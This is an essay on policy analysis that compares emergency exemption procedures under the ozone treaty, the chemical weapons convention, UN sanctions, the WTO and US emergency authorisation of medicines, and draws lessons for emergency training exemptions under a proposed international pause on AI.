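Countries can get exemptions for "essential" uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and of several other banned substances. The parties adopted the criteria in 1992 in Decision IV/25. A use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. There must be no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. The country must also have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing or recycled stocks must be unable to meet the need.

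Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored goods, has a separate exemption for "critical" uses. The conditions in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* (1997) are similar, but they replace the health or safety requirement with a requirement that going without the gas would cause "a significant market disruption". The applicant country itself decides whether this is so, and it must also show that it is working on alternatives.

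The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, an international group of experts, reviews both kinds of request. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/9*, countries must nominate essential uses by 31 January, and the panel reports by 30 April. The calendar for critical uses is much the same. According to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Notice to anyone engaged in the use of methyl bromide* (2019), nominations were due by 24 January and the panel's committee published its evaluation in mid-May. A working group then drafted a decision in June or July, and the parties voted between October and December.

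A decision therefore takes roughly nine to eleven months, and the exemption usually starts in the next calendar year. If a need arose in early February, just after the deadline, the country would wait about 23 months for permission to produce or import the substance. Large users plan further ahead. The United States submitted its request for 2009 on 15 December 2006, according to *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. The request covered 15 crops or uses, including tomatoes and strawberries.

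The parties can also fail to agree at their meeting. In 2003 they were so divided over methyl bromide that they called the first extraordinary meeting in the treaty's history for the following March, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21–25 October 2013* (2013).

### Asking first or telling afterwards

The older of the two fast routes is a paragraph of Decision VIII/9, from 1996. In an emergency, a country can apply to the Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, without waiting for the next meeting. After consulting the panel, the Secretariat can authorise up to 20 tonnes of a banned substance for an essential use. If possible, it should do this by transferring an existing exemption, so that the total does not rise. It then reports to the next meeting for "review and appropriate action".

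A year later the parties created a different procedure for methyl bromide. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a country facing an "emergency event" only has to notify the Secretariat before using up to 20 tonnes. Afterwards the Secretariat and the panel assess the use against the criteria for critical uses and report to the next meeting. The parties can then give guidance on future emergencies, including whether 20 tonnes is the right limit.

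Notification is faster because nobody outside the country has to agree, but it lets the country judge its own emergency, as the NIH did with the virus research it funded. Under prior approval, people with no stake in the project make that judgment, but Decision VIII/9 sets no deadline for their answer. The Secretariat works for the parties, so it may find refusing one of them awkward, though the panel's technical advice probably makes refusing easier.

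Neither decision defines an emergency, limits how many a country can have, or sets a penalty for a false claim. The worst consequence Decision IX/7 mentions for using methyl bromide without a good reason is guidance on future emergencies. The parties could accept such loose wording because a false claim could do only limited damage, since no government could use more than 20 tonnes. MIRI's draft treaty would instead give the Director-General a time limit of thirty days, which does much less to limit the size of a training run.

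### Four small requests

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/18*, *Decision X/6*, *Decision XXII/4* and *Decision XXIII/2* record four uses of the prior-approval route. Decisions from other years may record more.

| Country | Amount | Purpose | Period | Next meeting's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 tonnes of CFC-12 | Sterile aerosol talc, a medical product | 1997 | Approved |
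| Poland | 1.7 tonnes of CFC-113 | Torpedo maintenance | 1997–98 | Approved |
| Dominican Republic | 1.832 tonnes of CFC-113 | Diluting grease in the manufacture of medical devices | 2010–11 | Approved |
| Mexico | 6 tonnes of CFC-12 | Inhalers | 2011–12 | Approved |

The four requests total less than a single 20-tonne allowance. Mexico's, the largest, was under 1 percent of the roughly 808 tonnes that the parties allowed other countries for inhalers in 2012 through the ordinary process.

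The meetings approved each authorisation in a single sentence, without giving reasons or explaining what made the requests urgent. Torpedo maintenance and the manufacture of medical devices do not sound like sudden events, and the American and Polish requests are described as essential-use nominations. These countries may have discovered a need too late for the January deadline. If so, the emergency route mainly corrected small planning failures, which is useful, but we learn little from it about how the Secretariat would handle a dubious claim of a crisis.

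At least one of these needs continued, and by 1999 torpedo maintenance was on the list of ordinary exemptions in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XI/14*. A fast route should work this way, covering the gap until the ordinary procedure can take over. The long-running requests also went through the ordinary procedure. The Secretariat's *Essential uses*, a list of past decisions, includes seven on CFC-113 for Russia's aerospace industry, the last in 2014.

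The last two authorisations extended into the year after the meeting at which the parties reviewed them. If the parties had objected to Mexico's six tonnes in late 2011, they could still have stopped Mexico from using whatever remained.

### The route that nobody seems to have used

There is no known record of anyone using the methyl bromide route. It may still have been used, but the panel would have had to assess a 20-tonne release and the parties would have had to discuss it, so a record would probably exist.

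One possible reason is that 20 tonnes was too little to be worth the trouble. For the early years, this idea has some support from the figures for ordinary critical-use exemptions in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) and later decisions.

| Year | Ordinary exemptions (tonnes) | 20 tonnes as a share of these |
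|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 0.1% |
| 2010 | 3,572 | 0.6% |
| 2015 | 745 | 2.7% |
| 2020 | 82.9 | 24% |
| 2025 | 2.85 | about 700% |

In 2005, the first year of the ban for richer countries, the 20-tonne emergency limit was too small to matter to American agriculture, which had an exemption for about 9,500 tonnes. By 2025 the limit was seven times the world's ordinary exemption, which went to a single strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. If the cap had been the only obstacle, some country would probably have started using the emergency route once its needs fell below 20 tonnes. Canada instead kept applying for the ordinary exemption every year, and under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* it committed to not requesting one for 2026.

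Countries that used the other route also had to go before the next meeting, and at least four did. The duty to report may have discouraged weak claims, but it is hard to see why it would deter only users of methyl bromide.

Lack of need is the most convincing explanation, because growers and shippers had several other ways to get methyl bromide. The most important is a permanent exemption, with no limit on quantity, for quarantine (treating goods to stop pests from spreading) and for treatment shortly before export. A sudden invasion by a foreign insect, perhaps the most obvious methyl bromide emergency, would often fall under this exemption. In 2018, for instance, US regulators granted emergency exceptions for quarantine treatment of 36 commodities without using the treaty's 20-tonne emergency allowance (EHS Daily Advisor, 2018).

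Old stocks were another source. The treaty limits "consumption", but defines this as production plus imports minus exports, so gas that a country uses from its existing stocks does not count. The panel thinks unreported stocks may come to about 1,000 tonnes, or fifty emergency allowances. It warns that because of such stocks, a fall in exemptions does not prove that users have switched to alternatives.

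The parties granted exemptions generously at first through the ordinary route. PAN North America, a group that campaigns against pesticides, blames their 1997 decision to let economic arguments justify an exemption. Sixteen countries, led by the United States, then obtained exemptions for 2005, the year the phase-out was supposed to be complete. The criticism is fair for 2005, but the exemptions later shrank, apart from a few increases such as the one in 2015, when the ban began to apply to developing countries. Every user needed a new nomination to get another exemption, and the panel could recommend less than a country had asked for.

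The quarantine exemption has faced no such pressure. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026), nobody applied for a critical-use exemption in 2026, but quarantine and pre-shipment treatment used about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2024. That is half of what critical users were allowed in 2005. The panel says that safer alternatives work at least as well for many pre-shipment treatments, and that many countries are still confused about which treatments count as quarantine.

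This is a warning for an AI pause that exempts whole activities in advance, as MIRI's draft would. If nobody limits the amount of exempt training or regularly reviews the exemption, most of the world's large training runs could become exempt.

### What 20 tonnes would mean for AI training

There is no natural way to convert tonnes of gas into FLOP, but one can try scaling the cap by its share of the banned activity. The panel puts the methyl bromide phase-out at about 62,000 tonnes, so 20 tonnes is roughly one part in 3,100. MIRI's estimate of about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP each implies a total of at least 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The same share of that total is about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the draft's limit on new models. An emergency allowance of this size would not help an applicant who needed a new model above the limit.

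Another method is to count the users the cap would serve. For most of the 2010s the Canadian nursery's exemption was about 5.3 tonnes a year, so 20 tonnes could have supplied it for nearly four years. An AI equivalent might be enough computing for one defensive model, such as the 3 × 10^24 FLOP in the earlier example of a failing power grid. The two methods give results that differ by a factor of thirty and fall on opposite sides of the treaty's limit, so no single number follows from the analogy.

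The larger problem is how the harm grows. For a gas that damages the ozone layer, harm is roughly proportional to the quantity released, so the tonnage allowed under each emergency permission limits the harm it can do, and the total harm is at most the sum of those limits. Fifty permissions of 20 tonnes each, all for false emergencies, would add up to 1,000 tonnes, about a sixteenth of the ordinary exemptions for 2005. The parties could trust each other because no single mistake would do much harm.

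A training run has no such guarantee. Its expected harm is the probability that it produces a model capable of a catastrophe, multiplied by the loss if it does. A cap on training FLOP protects the world only if that probability is small for every run below the cap, and nobody knows how the probability changes with compute. It might rise gradually, in which case a modest emergency allowance would add a modest risk, much as with methyl bromide. Or it might jump at the scale where models gain a particular ability, such as taking over the research that improves them. In that case, permitting one run just above that scale could do more harm than permitting hundreds below it.

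For the same reason, an emergency cap for AI should limit the total training of each model, including any it received before the emergency. The ozone treaty can add up national totals because twenty tonnes does the same damage to the ozone layer whether it comes from one country or twenty. But a thousand separate models of 10^21 FLOP are much less worrying than one of 10^24, although the totals are equal. And ten successive permissions of 10^23 FLOP, if all were spent on the same model, would add 10^24 to whatever training it had already received.

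For the same reason, transfers of exemptions would work less well for AI training. The parties let New Zealand and Australia transfer exemptions for inhalers in 1997, and a tonne given up in one country offset a tonne used in the other. If ten developers each gave up a run of 10^23 FLOP so that a government could do one of 10^24, the risk might increase even though the total compute stayed the same.

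A fixed compute cap would also go out of date. Twenty tonnes of methyl bromide does about as much damage now as it did in 1997, but better algorithms make it possible to train a more capable model with the same number of FLOP. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites, a run of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP five years from now could match a run of 10^24 FLOP today. The parties to a pause would have to lower the emergency cap regularly, or the allowance would become more dangerous without a vote to increase it.

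Agreeing on a quantity in advance would still be useful, because governments could argue about the number once, before any emergency, and the official handling a request would know the most that could be granted. Prior approval is the better model for any run that might produce a dangerous new system, because a review at the next annual meeting could not undo it. Notification could be enough for small amounts of further training on models that are already widely available. In an emergency, a government could notify the technical body, start at once without the inspectors' approval, stay within the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for existing models, and hand over its records afterwards. The extra risk would be fairly small if attackers could already download the same model and train it themselves.

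## How international bodies decide between meetings

An intersessional decision is one that governments or officials make for an international body between its regular meetings. Most bodies leave exceptions to governments, which have to agree even when the matter is urgent, but the ozone Secretariat can release up to 20 tonnes of a banned substance on its own authority. The time that intersessional decisions take varies widely.

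| Decision | Body | Legal basis | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, 27 September 2013 | Executive Council of the chemical weapons organisation | Chemical Weapons Convention, Articles IV and V | 15 days from Syria's first notice |
| Release of frozen money for basic expenses, since December 2002 | UN committee on al-Qaida and Taliban sanctions | Security Council Resolution 1452 | At most 48 hours, later three working days |
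| Aid shipments to North Korea, since 2018 | UN committee on North Korea sanctions | Security Council Resolution 2397 | From days to about nine months |
| Looser patent rules for COVID-19 vaccines, 17 June 2022 | Ministerial Conference of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | WTO Agreement, Article IX | 20 months from the first proposal |

The WTO's ministers made their decision at a regular conference, so it was not strictly a decision between meetings. The delay is still worth explaining because the WTO could have acted sooner without them.

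### Fifteen days to a plan for Syria

On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes in response. Syria had never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 12 September it told the UN Secretary-General that it intended to apply the convention provisionally, and two days later it formally joined.

Provisional application means that a state starts carrying out a treaty's obligations before the treaty enters into force for it. New members of the convention normally wait 30 days, as The Forward's *Doubts Persist As Syria Becomes Full Member of Anti-Chemical Weapons Treaty* explains, so Syria's membership would begin only on 14 October. Its declaration closed that gap. The UN circulated the declaration to the other members and none of them objected, according to the OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons*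 (2013), the decision that followed. (The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the convention.)

The OPCW's Executive Council, a standing body of 41 governments, adopted the decision on Syria's chemical weapons on 27 September, and it took effect at once, according to AFP's *Chemical watchdog adopts Syrian disarmament plan*. The council did not need to amend the convention or consult all 189 members, because the convention already said that a country joining after 2007 must destroy its weapons as soon as possible, and that the council would set the order of destruction and the methods of checking it.

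The OPCW gave Syria seven days to supply details of its stockpile and the locations of its facilities. Inspections had to begin by 1 October, almost two weeks before Syria became a full member. Syria had until 1 November to destroy its production equipment and until mid-2014 to eliminate everything else. If the Director-General reported any delay or lack of cooperation, the council would meet within 24 hours.

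The council acted quickly mainly because the United States and Russia had finished most of the hard bargaining before it met. Russia, Syria's ally, had vetoed three UN Security Council resolutions on Syria. But on 14 September, after three days of talks in Geneva, the two governments presented a joint framework for eliminating the weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the council adopted the foundation of that framework two weeks later, including the mid-2014 deadline.

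The council also postponed the detailed milestones and gave itself until 15 November to settle them. It adopted the OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) on that day. Splitting the decision let inspectors start while diplomats were still arguing about the schedule.

The special meeting gained only eleven days, because the council's next regular session began on 8 October, according to the OPCW's *Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force* (2013). That session was the council's 74th since the convention took effect in 1997, or about one every 2.7 months. By the earlier formula, a request arriving at random would wait about 40 days for a council that meets this often, compared with six months for one that meets annually. The council overseeing a pause on AI training could shorten many waits by meeting more often, without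 any emergency procedure.

The Syrian case is weaker evidence for fast exemptions than for fast restrictions, because the council was imposing duties on a state that had asked for them, not letting a government keep a weapon. A mistake would also have been fairly easy to correct. Provisional application would help an AI pause in the same way, since a country that signed the treaty could stop its large training runs and admit inspectors immediately, without waiting for its parliament to ratify it.

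The council added that its decision "does not create any precedent for the future". An AI treaty might use similar wording to reassure governments that one exemption would not commit them to the next. The wording would probably help a little in the negotiations, but a later applicant could still cite the earlier case.

### Silence as permission in UN sanctions

UN sanctions often freeze the money of the people they target, who may then be unable to pay for food or rent. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1452* (2002) created two exemptions from the freeze on people linked to al-Qaida and the Taliban. For basic expenses, a government notifies the sanctions committee that it intends to release money, and can do so unless the committee decides against it within 48 hours. Extraordinary expenses need the committee's approval.

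The UN Security Council (2002) counted food, rent, medicine, taxes, insurance, utility bills and reasonable legal fees as basic expenses. It is reasonable to treat silence as permission for these payments because they are small and familiar, and a government that wrongly releases one does little damage.

In Resolution 1735 of 2006, the Security Council extended the period from 48 hours to three working days, according to the United Nations. The change matters most at weekends, because a notice sent on a Friday evening would once have cleared by Sunday evening, before many diplomats had read it. It would now clear on Wednesday.

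Under this procedure, stopping a payment requires a negative decision from the whole committee. Sanctions committees work by consensus, so one member who objects probably cannot block a payment.

The North Korea committee, made up of the fifteen members of the Security Council, also treats silence as consent, but there a single objection is enough to stop a request. A proposal passes automatically if nobody objects within five days, according to Asia Business Daily's *UN Extends Humanitarian North Korea Aid Sanctions Exemption Period to 9 Months*. For outbreaks and natural disasters, the deadline is two working days. The UN Security Council 1718 Committee's *Chair's statement* (2024) says the committee has also used this faster procedure to extend and amend existing exemptions.

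The UN Security Council 1718 Committee's *Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7* (2018), in its current version, sets out in advance what applicants have to provide: an itemised list of goods, details of the shipping route and of everyone involved in the transfer, and a plan to keep the aid from being diverted. Applicants get a blank form and can ask to see earlier successful requests. In an emergency, an aid group can write directly to the committee's secretary without going through a government. Exemptions normally last nine months. The committee publishes its approval letters so that banks, suppliers and customs officers can check them. This would be worth copying for AI, since a data centre could then confirm that a customer's large training run was authorised.

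### How long aid groups waited

Actual waits have often been much longer than these deadlines. Exemptions for aid to North Korea took an average of 99 days in 2018 and 15 days in the first part of 2019, according to 38 North's *The Human Costs of UN Sanctions and Funding Shortfalls for Humanitarian Aid* (2019). The longest took more than five months. The average wait fell even though the committee approved more requests, with NK News counting 15 approvals in 2018 and 38 in 2019.

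A change in the American position seems to have shortened the average wait more than the committee's new guidelines did, though better forms may have helped. The committee issued the guidelines in August 2018, but that November the United States was still holding up requests for items such as tractors and plumbing parts. Its ambassador, Nikki Haley, said the country "is going to take our time", according to Vietnam Investment Review's *US delays UN approval of North Korean aid requests*. The average wait did not drop until January.

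38 North estimated that the delays of 2018 caused at least 535 deaths. The figure is rough and assumes that aid programmes ran at half capacity while they waited. In the same calculation, it attributed far more deaths to a lack of funding. Even so, a slow answer can do irreversible harm without anyone formally refusing the request.

The delays returned in 2025. On 5 February 2026 the committee unanimously cleared 17 aid projects that had been pending since the first half of 2025, according to a diplomatic source cited by Kim (2026) in *UN Security Council to exempt sanctions on humanitarian aid for North Korea*. Asia Business Daily's *UN Grants Sanctions Exemptions for Some Projects on North Korea* says the projects had waited about nine months, reportedly because the United States opposed them. Dhaka Tribune's *UN to give sanction exemptions on North Korea aid projects* (2026) also says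 the United States had blocked the approvals.

All 17 requests were to extend exemptions the committee had already granted. The committee had used its two-day procedure for such requests, and the wait was as long as a standard exemption lasts.

The committee had no chair for part of this period, but the vacancy can't have been much of an obstacle once the United States had changed its position. Members settled the 2025 appointment only in May, and had not filled the post for 2026 by 1 February, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The committee approved the 17 projects four days later.

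Other governments use the same power. In December 2025 the United States asked the committee to add seven ships to the sanctions list, and Security Council Report says China and Russia apparently put the request on hold until mid-June. Aid approvals have remained rare. A waiver on 18 September 2026 for medical equipment for disabled children was the first the committee had confirmed in four months, according to *US nonprofit cleared to send medical equipment for North Korean children* (Reddy, 2026).

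### An exemption that needs no decision

In Resolution 2664, adopted on 9 December 2022, the Security Council exempted humanitarian work from the asset freezes in all its sanctions programmes. The UN, the Red Cross and many other aid organisations no longer have to ask for approval and wait for an answer before making a payment that a freeze would otherwise forbid.

The exemption covers only asset freezes, however, as the UN Security Council 1718 Committee points out. North Korea also faces bans on whole categories of goods, so a charity may be free to pay for a water system but still need permission to ship the pipes. Only certain kinds of organisation qualify for the exemption, and the committee is supposed to watch for aid being diverted.

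38 North proposed extending the idea to goods, with a list of low-risk items such as syringes and wheelchairs that would need no permission. The exemptions for whole activities in MIRI's draft would serve the same purpose for AI, but probably not for defensive hacking models, because they resemble offensive ones much more closely than medical supplies resemble weapons.

### Twenty months for a vaccine waiver

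On 2 October 2020, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend parts of its agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, so that more countries could make vaccines, treatments and tests for COVID-19. The proposal covered copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets as well as patents. *From Necessity to Flexibility* dates a revised version, with many more sponsors, to 21 May 2021. Over a hundred countries came to support a waiver, while a smaller group of richer ones opposed it.

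WTO rules allow a waiver request to be decided quickly, without waiting for ministers to meet. Under Article IX of the agreement that founded the WTO, the council responsible for TRIPS has at most 90 days to consider a request and must then report to the Ministerial Conference. Ministers meet only every couple of years, but the WTO's General Council can carry out their functions in between, as Third World Network notes.

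The WTO's members did not agree, and the 90-day limit could not make them. The limit applies to considering a request, and a council can meet it by reporting that it has reached no conclusion. The ozone treaty's parties and the North Korea committee knew what they were being asked to permit, but WTO members disagreed about whether patents were holding back vaccine supplies at all. The companies that stood to lose were also based mainly in the countries that objected.

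The breakthrough came from private talks between India, South Africa, the United States and the European Union. The talks began in December 2021 and a draft leaked on 15 March 2022, according to Mondaq's *Breaking News from the WTO*. That was 529 days after the first proposal. Ministers adopted a similar text 94 days later, on 17 June. As with Syria, most of the time went into finding terms the main powers could accept.

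The WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) was much narrower than the proposal, covering patents on vaccines but not treatments or tests. It lets any developing country authorise a manufacturer to use a patent without the owner's consent and without first trying to negotiate. The country can also export any share of the vaccines to other developing countries, whereas the usual rules require such production to be mainly for the home market.

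TRIPS already let governments skip negotiations with a patent owner in a national emergency, so the decision mainly added the right to export. Knowledge Ecology International's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) fairly calls the decision a "narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, not a waiver". Governments that wanted help in the first winter of the pandemic got a small part of it after the second winter.

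The WTO's safeguards on waivers are better than its timing. Under Article IX, any waiver must state the exceptional circumstances that justify it, the conditions for using it and the date it ends. If it lasts more than a year, ministers must review it annually. The vaccine decision cites the pandemic and runs for five years, until June 2027, with a review each year. The General Council can extend it, taking the exceptional circumstances into account. A country that uses it must report the manufacturer, the product and the duration as soon as possible.

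An AI treaty could copy most of this, because stating a reason and an end date takes an applicant almost no time. But annual reviews would be far too slow for a nine-day training run.

Two of the WTO's deadlines were also weak. Members promised to decide within six months whether to extend the decision to treatments and tests, but the text does not provide for what happens if they fail. In 1995 the WTO suspended one type of legal complaint under TRIPS for five years. Members have kept extending the suspension, most recently in 2024, according to the South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). The suspension may well be good policy, but members were still extending this temporary measure more than two decades after it was first due to expire.

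### What set the speed

A small council helps mainly because it has fewer members who might object. If each of n members independently has a 5 percent chance of objecting to a request, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95^n. That is about 90 percent for a council of two, 46 percent for a committee of fifteen, and 0.02 percent for the WTO, which had 164 members in 2022.

Governments do not really object independently, because allies tend to follow one another. This is why agreement between Washington and Moscow mattered so much more in 2013 than the number of seats on the OPCW's council. How quickly a council can decide depends more on its number of separate camps than on its number of members. MIRI's council of the United States and China would therefore be slower than its size suggests, since its only two members are rivals. The Geneva talks suggest that they could settle a request in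 an afternoon if they agreed, but if either objected, the request could be delayed for as long as the 17 aid projects were.

Prepared forms and criteria mostly save time on the parts of a request that nobody disputes, but they would still be worth having for AI. An applicant would know beforehand that it must state the size and purpose of the run, the training data, who will hold the weights, and why an existing model won't do. Without a standard list, an official who wanted to stall could keep asking for more documents.

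A deadline speeds up a decision only if missing it has a consequence. Under Resolution 1452, the payment goes ahead when the deadline passes, so delay helps the applicant. In the North Korea committee, a member can suspend the deadline by objecting, and delay then helps that member. The book version of MIRI's treaty is closer to Resolution 1452 because it approves smaller training runs by default, although the agency can extend its review.

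Applying the first model to large training runs would be reckless. If the United States and China both had to object to block a run, each could approve its own runs by not objecting. MIRI's November draft treats silence as refusal, which is safer for such runs, even though it lets a rival stall them.

The United States and China could save time in an emergency by agreeing beforehand on a FLOP cap, the buildings where a defensive run could take place, the inspectors who would watch it and the point at which the developer must delete the weights. The council would then only have to decide whether a particular request met those terms. The United States and Russia took three days to agree on similar terms for Syria's chemical weapons in the Geneva framework, but they were disarming another country. The United States and China would take longer to agree on what each could train for its own defence.

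## Emergency use authorization of medicines

Anyone deciding an urgent request to train a model during an AI pause would have to judge whether there is an emergency and whether the proposed model is a good response to it. US medicines law separates these two decisions. The health secretary declares that an emergency justifies exceptions, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, then decides on each product. Congress created this procedure in 2003 as section 564 of the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act. The FDA used it for hundreds of tests, treatments and other products during the COVID-19 pandemic.

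### How an authorisation begins and ends

The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* requires one of four grounds for the health secretary's declaration. The homeland security secretary can find a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. The defence secretary can make a similar finding about a military emergency, and the health secretary about a public health emergency. The fourth ground is a material threat that the government has formally identified. A "significant potential" for an emergency is enough for each of the first three, so the government can act before anybody falls ill.

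An applicant, often another government agency, then asks the FDA to authorise a product. If there is time, the FDA consults the directors of the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the health department's head of emergency preparedness. The FDA can grant the request only if the disease is serious or life-threatening and it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective. The known and potential benefits must also outweigh the known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

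The last requirement can be met even when an approved drug exists. Under FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), an approved drug can count as unavailable if there is too little of it to meet the whole need, and as inadequate if some patients are allergic to it or cannot swallow the pills.

The FDA also encourages developers to send in their data before an emergency. It can authorise a product in advance, because some attacks would leave only hours to hand out the treatment.

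For an unapproved product, the FDA must attach certain conditions as far as practicable. Doctors and patients must be told about the product's risks and benefits, including how much is unknown, and patients must be told that they can refuse it. Manufacturers must keep records that the FDA can inspect, and there must be a system for reporting harmful effects. The FDA may, but need not, also require data collection on whether the product works.

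The FDA can revoke an authorisation if the emergency has passed, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if public health otherwise requires it. The health secretary can also terminate the declaration, which, after a period of notice, ends every authorisation that depends on it. A declaration has no fixed expiry date and generally continues until the health secretary ends it, as the FDA's *FAQs* explains.

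### What "may be effective" means

To approve a new drug in the ordinary way, the FDA needs "substantial evidence" that it works, which normally means well-controlled trials in people. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) contrast this with the emergency standard in a law article. For an emergency authorisation, the FDA considers data from such trials "if available", along with laboratory results, animal studies and anything else that bears on the question. (Accelerated approval, a separate route, gives some drugs a licence before there is proof that patients live longer or feel better.)

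The emergency standard is a minimum. In 2020 the FDA required far more evidence for COVID-19 vaccines than it had required for the drug hydroxychloroquine, under the same law and declaration.

The World Health Organization's Emergency Use Listing is an international counterpart to national emergency authorization, covering unlicensed vaccines, medicines and tests. WHO experts assess the evidence, and the manufacturer must commit to finishing the product's development. UN agencies use the listing when they decide what to buy, and countries with small regulators can rely on it instead of repeating the work. Each government still decides whether to allow the product. An AI pause could borrow the shared assessment, but it could not leave approval to each government, because a dangerous model trained in one country could harm all the others.

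### Hydroxychloroquine: authorised in a day, revoked in 79

The declaration for COVID-19 drugs took effect on 27 March 2020, according to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*. The next day the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a government agency that develops medicines for emergencies, asked for permission to use hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine from the national stockpile, and the FDA granted it the same day. BARDA, the FDA and the health secretary all belonged to the same department, and BARDA was part of the preparedness office that the FDA is supposed to consult. The law had separated the declaration from the authorization, but it had not made the people who decided on them independent of the applicant.

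When the FDA revoked the authorisation, it described the evidence it had relied on to grant it (FDA, 2020). In the laboratory, the drugs acted against the virus at concentrations that seemed achievable with safe doses. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients described improvement compared with an unspecified control. French researchers had given hydroxychloroquine to 20 patients, some of whom also took an antibiotic, and found that their virus levels fell over six days, but the researchers had not assigned the drug at random. Doctors already knew the side effects well because both drugs were established malaria treatments.

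The FDA limited the authorisation to hospital patients who could not take part in a clinical trial. It also had a practical reason to release the stockpile, because so many doctors were already prescribing the drugs for COVID-19 that supplies were under strain for trials and for patients who took them for other diseases.

By June there was better evidence. In a trial that randomly assigned 150 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine or standard care, the drug did not clear the virus any faster. The FDA also cited Britain's RECOVERY trial, a large randomised trial that had found no benefit. *Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2020) later reported its full results.

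The literature review *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports that 27.0 percent of the 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25.0 percent of the 3,155 on usual care. The difference may have been due to chance, but the 95 percent confidence interval ranged from a 3 percent lower death rate with the drug to a 23 percent higher one, which made a worthwhile benefit unlikely. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group stopped enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine on 5 June, and the FDA revoked the authorization ten days later.

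The FDA's pharmacologists found part of the mistake without a new trial. They re-examined the original laboratory papers and concluded that the comparison with drug levels in the lungs had been wrong. It should have counted only the free drug outside cells, and the authorised doses would have produced far too little of that. A dose large enough to work would probably have been toxic. The pharmacologists finished this review on 15 May, seven weeks after the authorisation. A few more days in March might have caught the error.

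The emergency route still worked roughly as intended, since the FDA revoked the authorization in less than three months. It was able to act that quickly largely because researchers in Britain were running a proper trial at the time.

### Two months' follow-up for vaccines

On 6 October 2020 the FDA published guidance on the evidence it wanted before authorising a COVID-19 vaccine. Companies had to follow trial participants for a median of two months after their last dose, according to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). This meant following at least half of the participants for two months or more, so that side effects appearing weeks later would have time to show. The FDA also wanted to see at least five severe cases of COVID-19 among participants who received a placebo. It expected companies to follow well over 3,000 vaccinated people for serious side effects,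 according to TechTarget's *FDA Issues Guidance for Emergency Use of COVID-19 Vaccines*.

These requirements made it unlikely that the FDA would authorise a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) cites news reports that the White House had blocked the stricter guidance, but two administration officials told KUNC's reporters that it had merely been going through review.

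The trials were much larger than the minimum, with about 43,000 participants in Pfizer's and about 30,000 in Moderna's. Both began in late July. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. This was about four and a half months after the trials started and nine to ten weeks after the FDA published its requirements.

Waiting did serious harm, because people were dying of COVID-19 throughout the autumn. But the FDA was considering a new vaccine for most of the population, nearly all of them healthy, and a rare side effect could have injured thousands of people before anyone noticed it. Hydroxychloroquine was a familiar drug for people already in hospital, so authorizing it wrongly seemed less dangerous. Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, also argued that public confidence would depend on the rigour of the criteria,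 including the length of follow-up.

Publishing the requirements in advance probably helped the FDA as well. An official who wanted an early authorisation would have had to explain publicly why the agency should abandon its own criteria. If the United States and China agreed beforehand on terms for defensive training runs, those terms could include the tests a model must pass.

### Whether early access made trials harder

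An authorisation can make it harder to learn whether a treatment works. Patients who can get the treatment outside a trial may refuse to join one that could give them a placebo, and hospitals may prefer the simpler paperwork of treating them outside it. The usual example is convalescent plasma, the liquid part of recovered patients' blood, which contains antibodies to the infection.

Before the FDA authorised convalescent plasma for COVID-19 on 23 August 2020, Americans could get it through an expanded access programme, which provides unapproved treatments outside clinical trials. *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (Gustafson, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers planned for 5,000 patients and enrolled 105,717. The programme produced useful safety data but could not show reliably whether plasma saved lives, because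 it had not randomly assigned some patients to go without it.

Many of the 2,239 participating sites could not have run a trial anyway, since nearly half had not started one in the two years before the pandemic. But 378 started a randomised trial of some COVID-19 drug or biological product before the authorisation, and only 78 started one of plasma. About 300 sites were therefore able to run such a trial but did not start one of plasma, which they were already giving to patients. Gustafson and colleagues suggest that some sites may have found the access programme easier than a trial, though they do not know how many of the programme's patients those sites treated.

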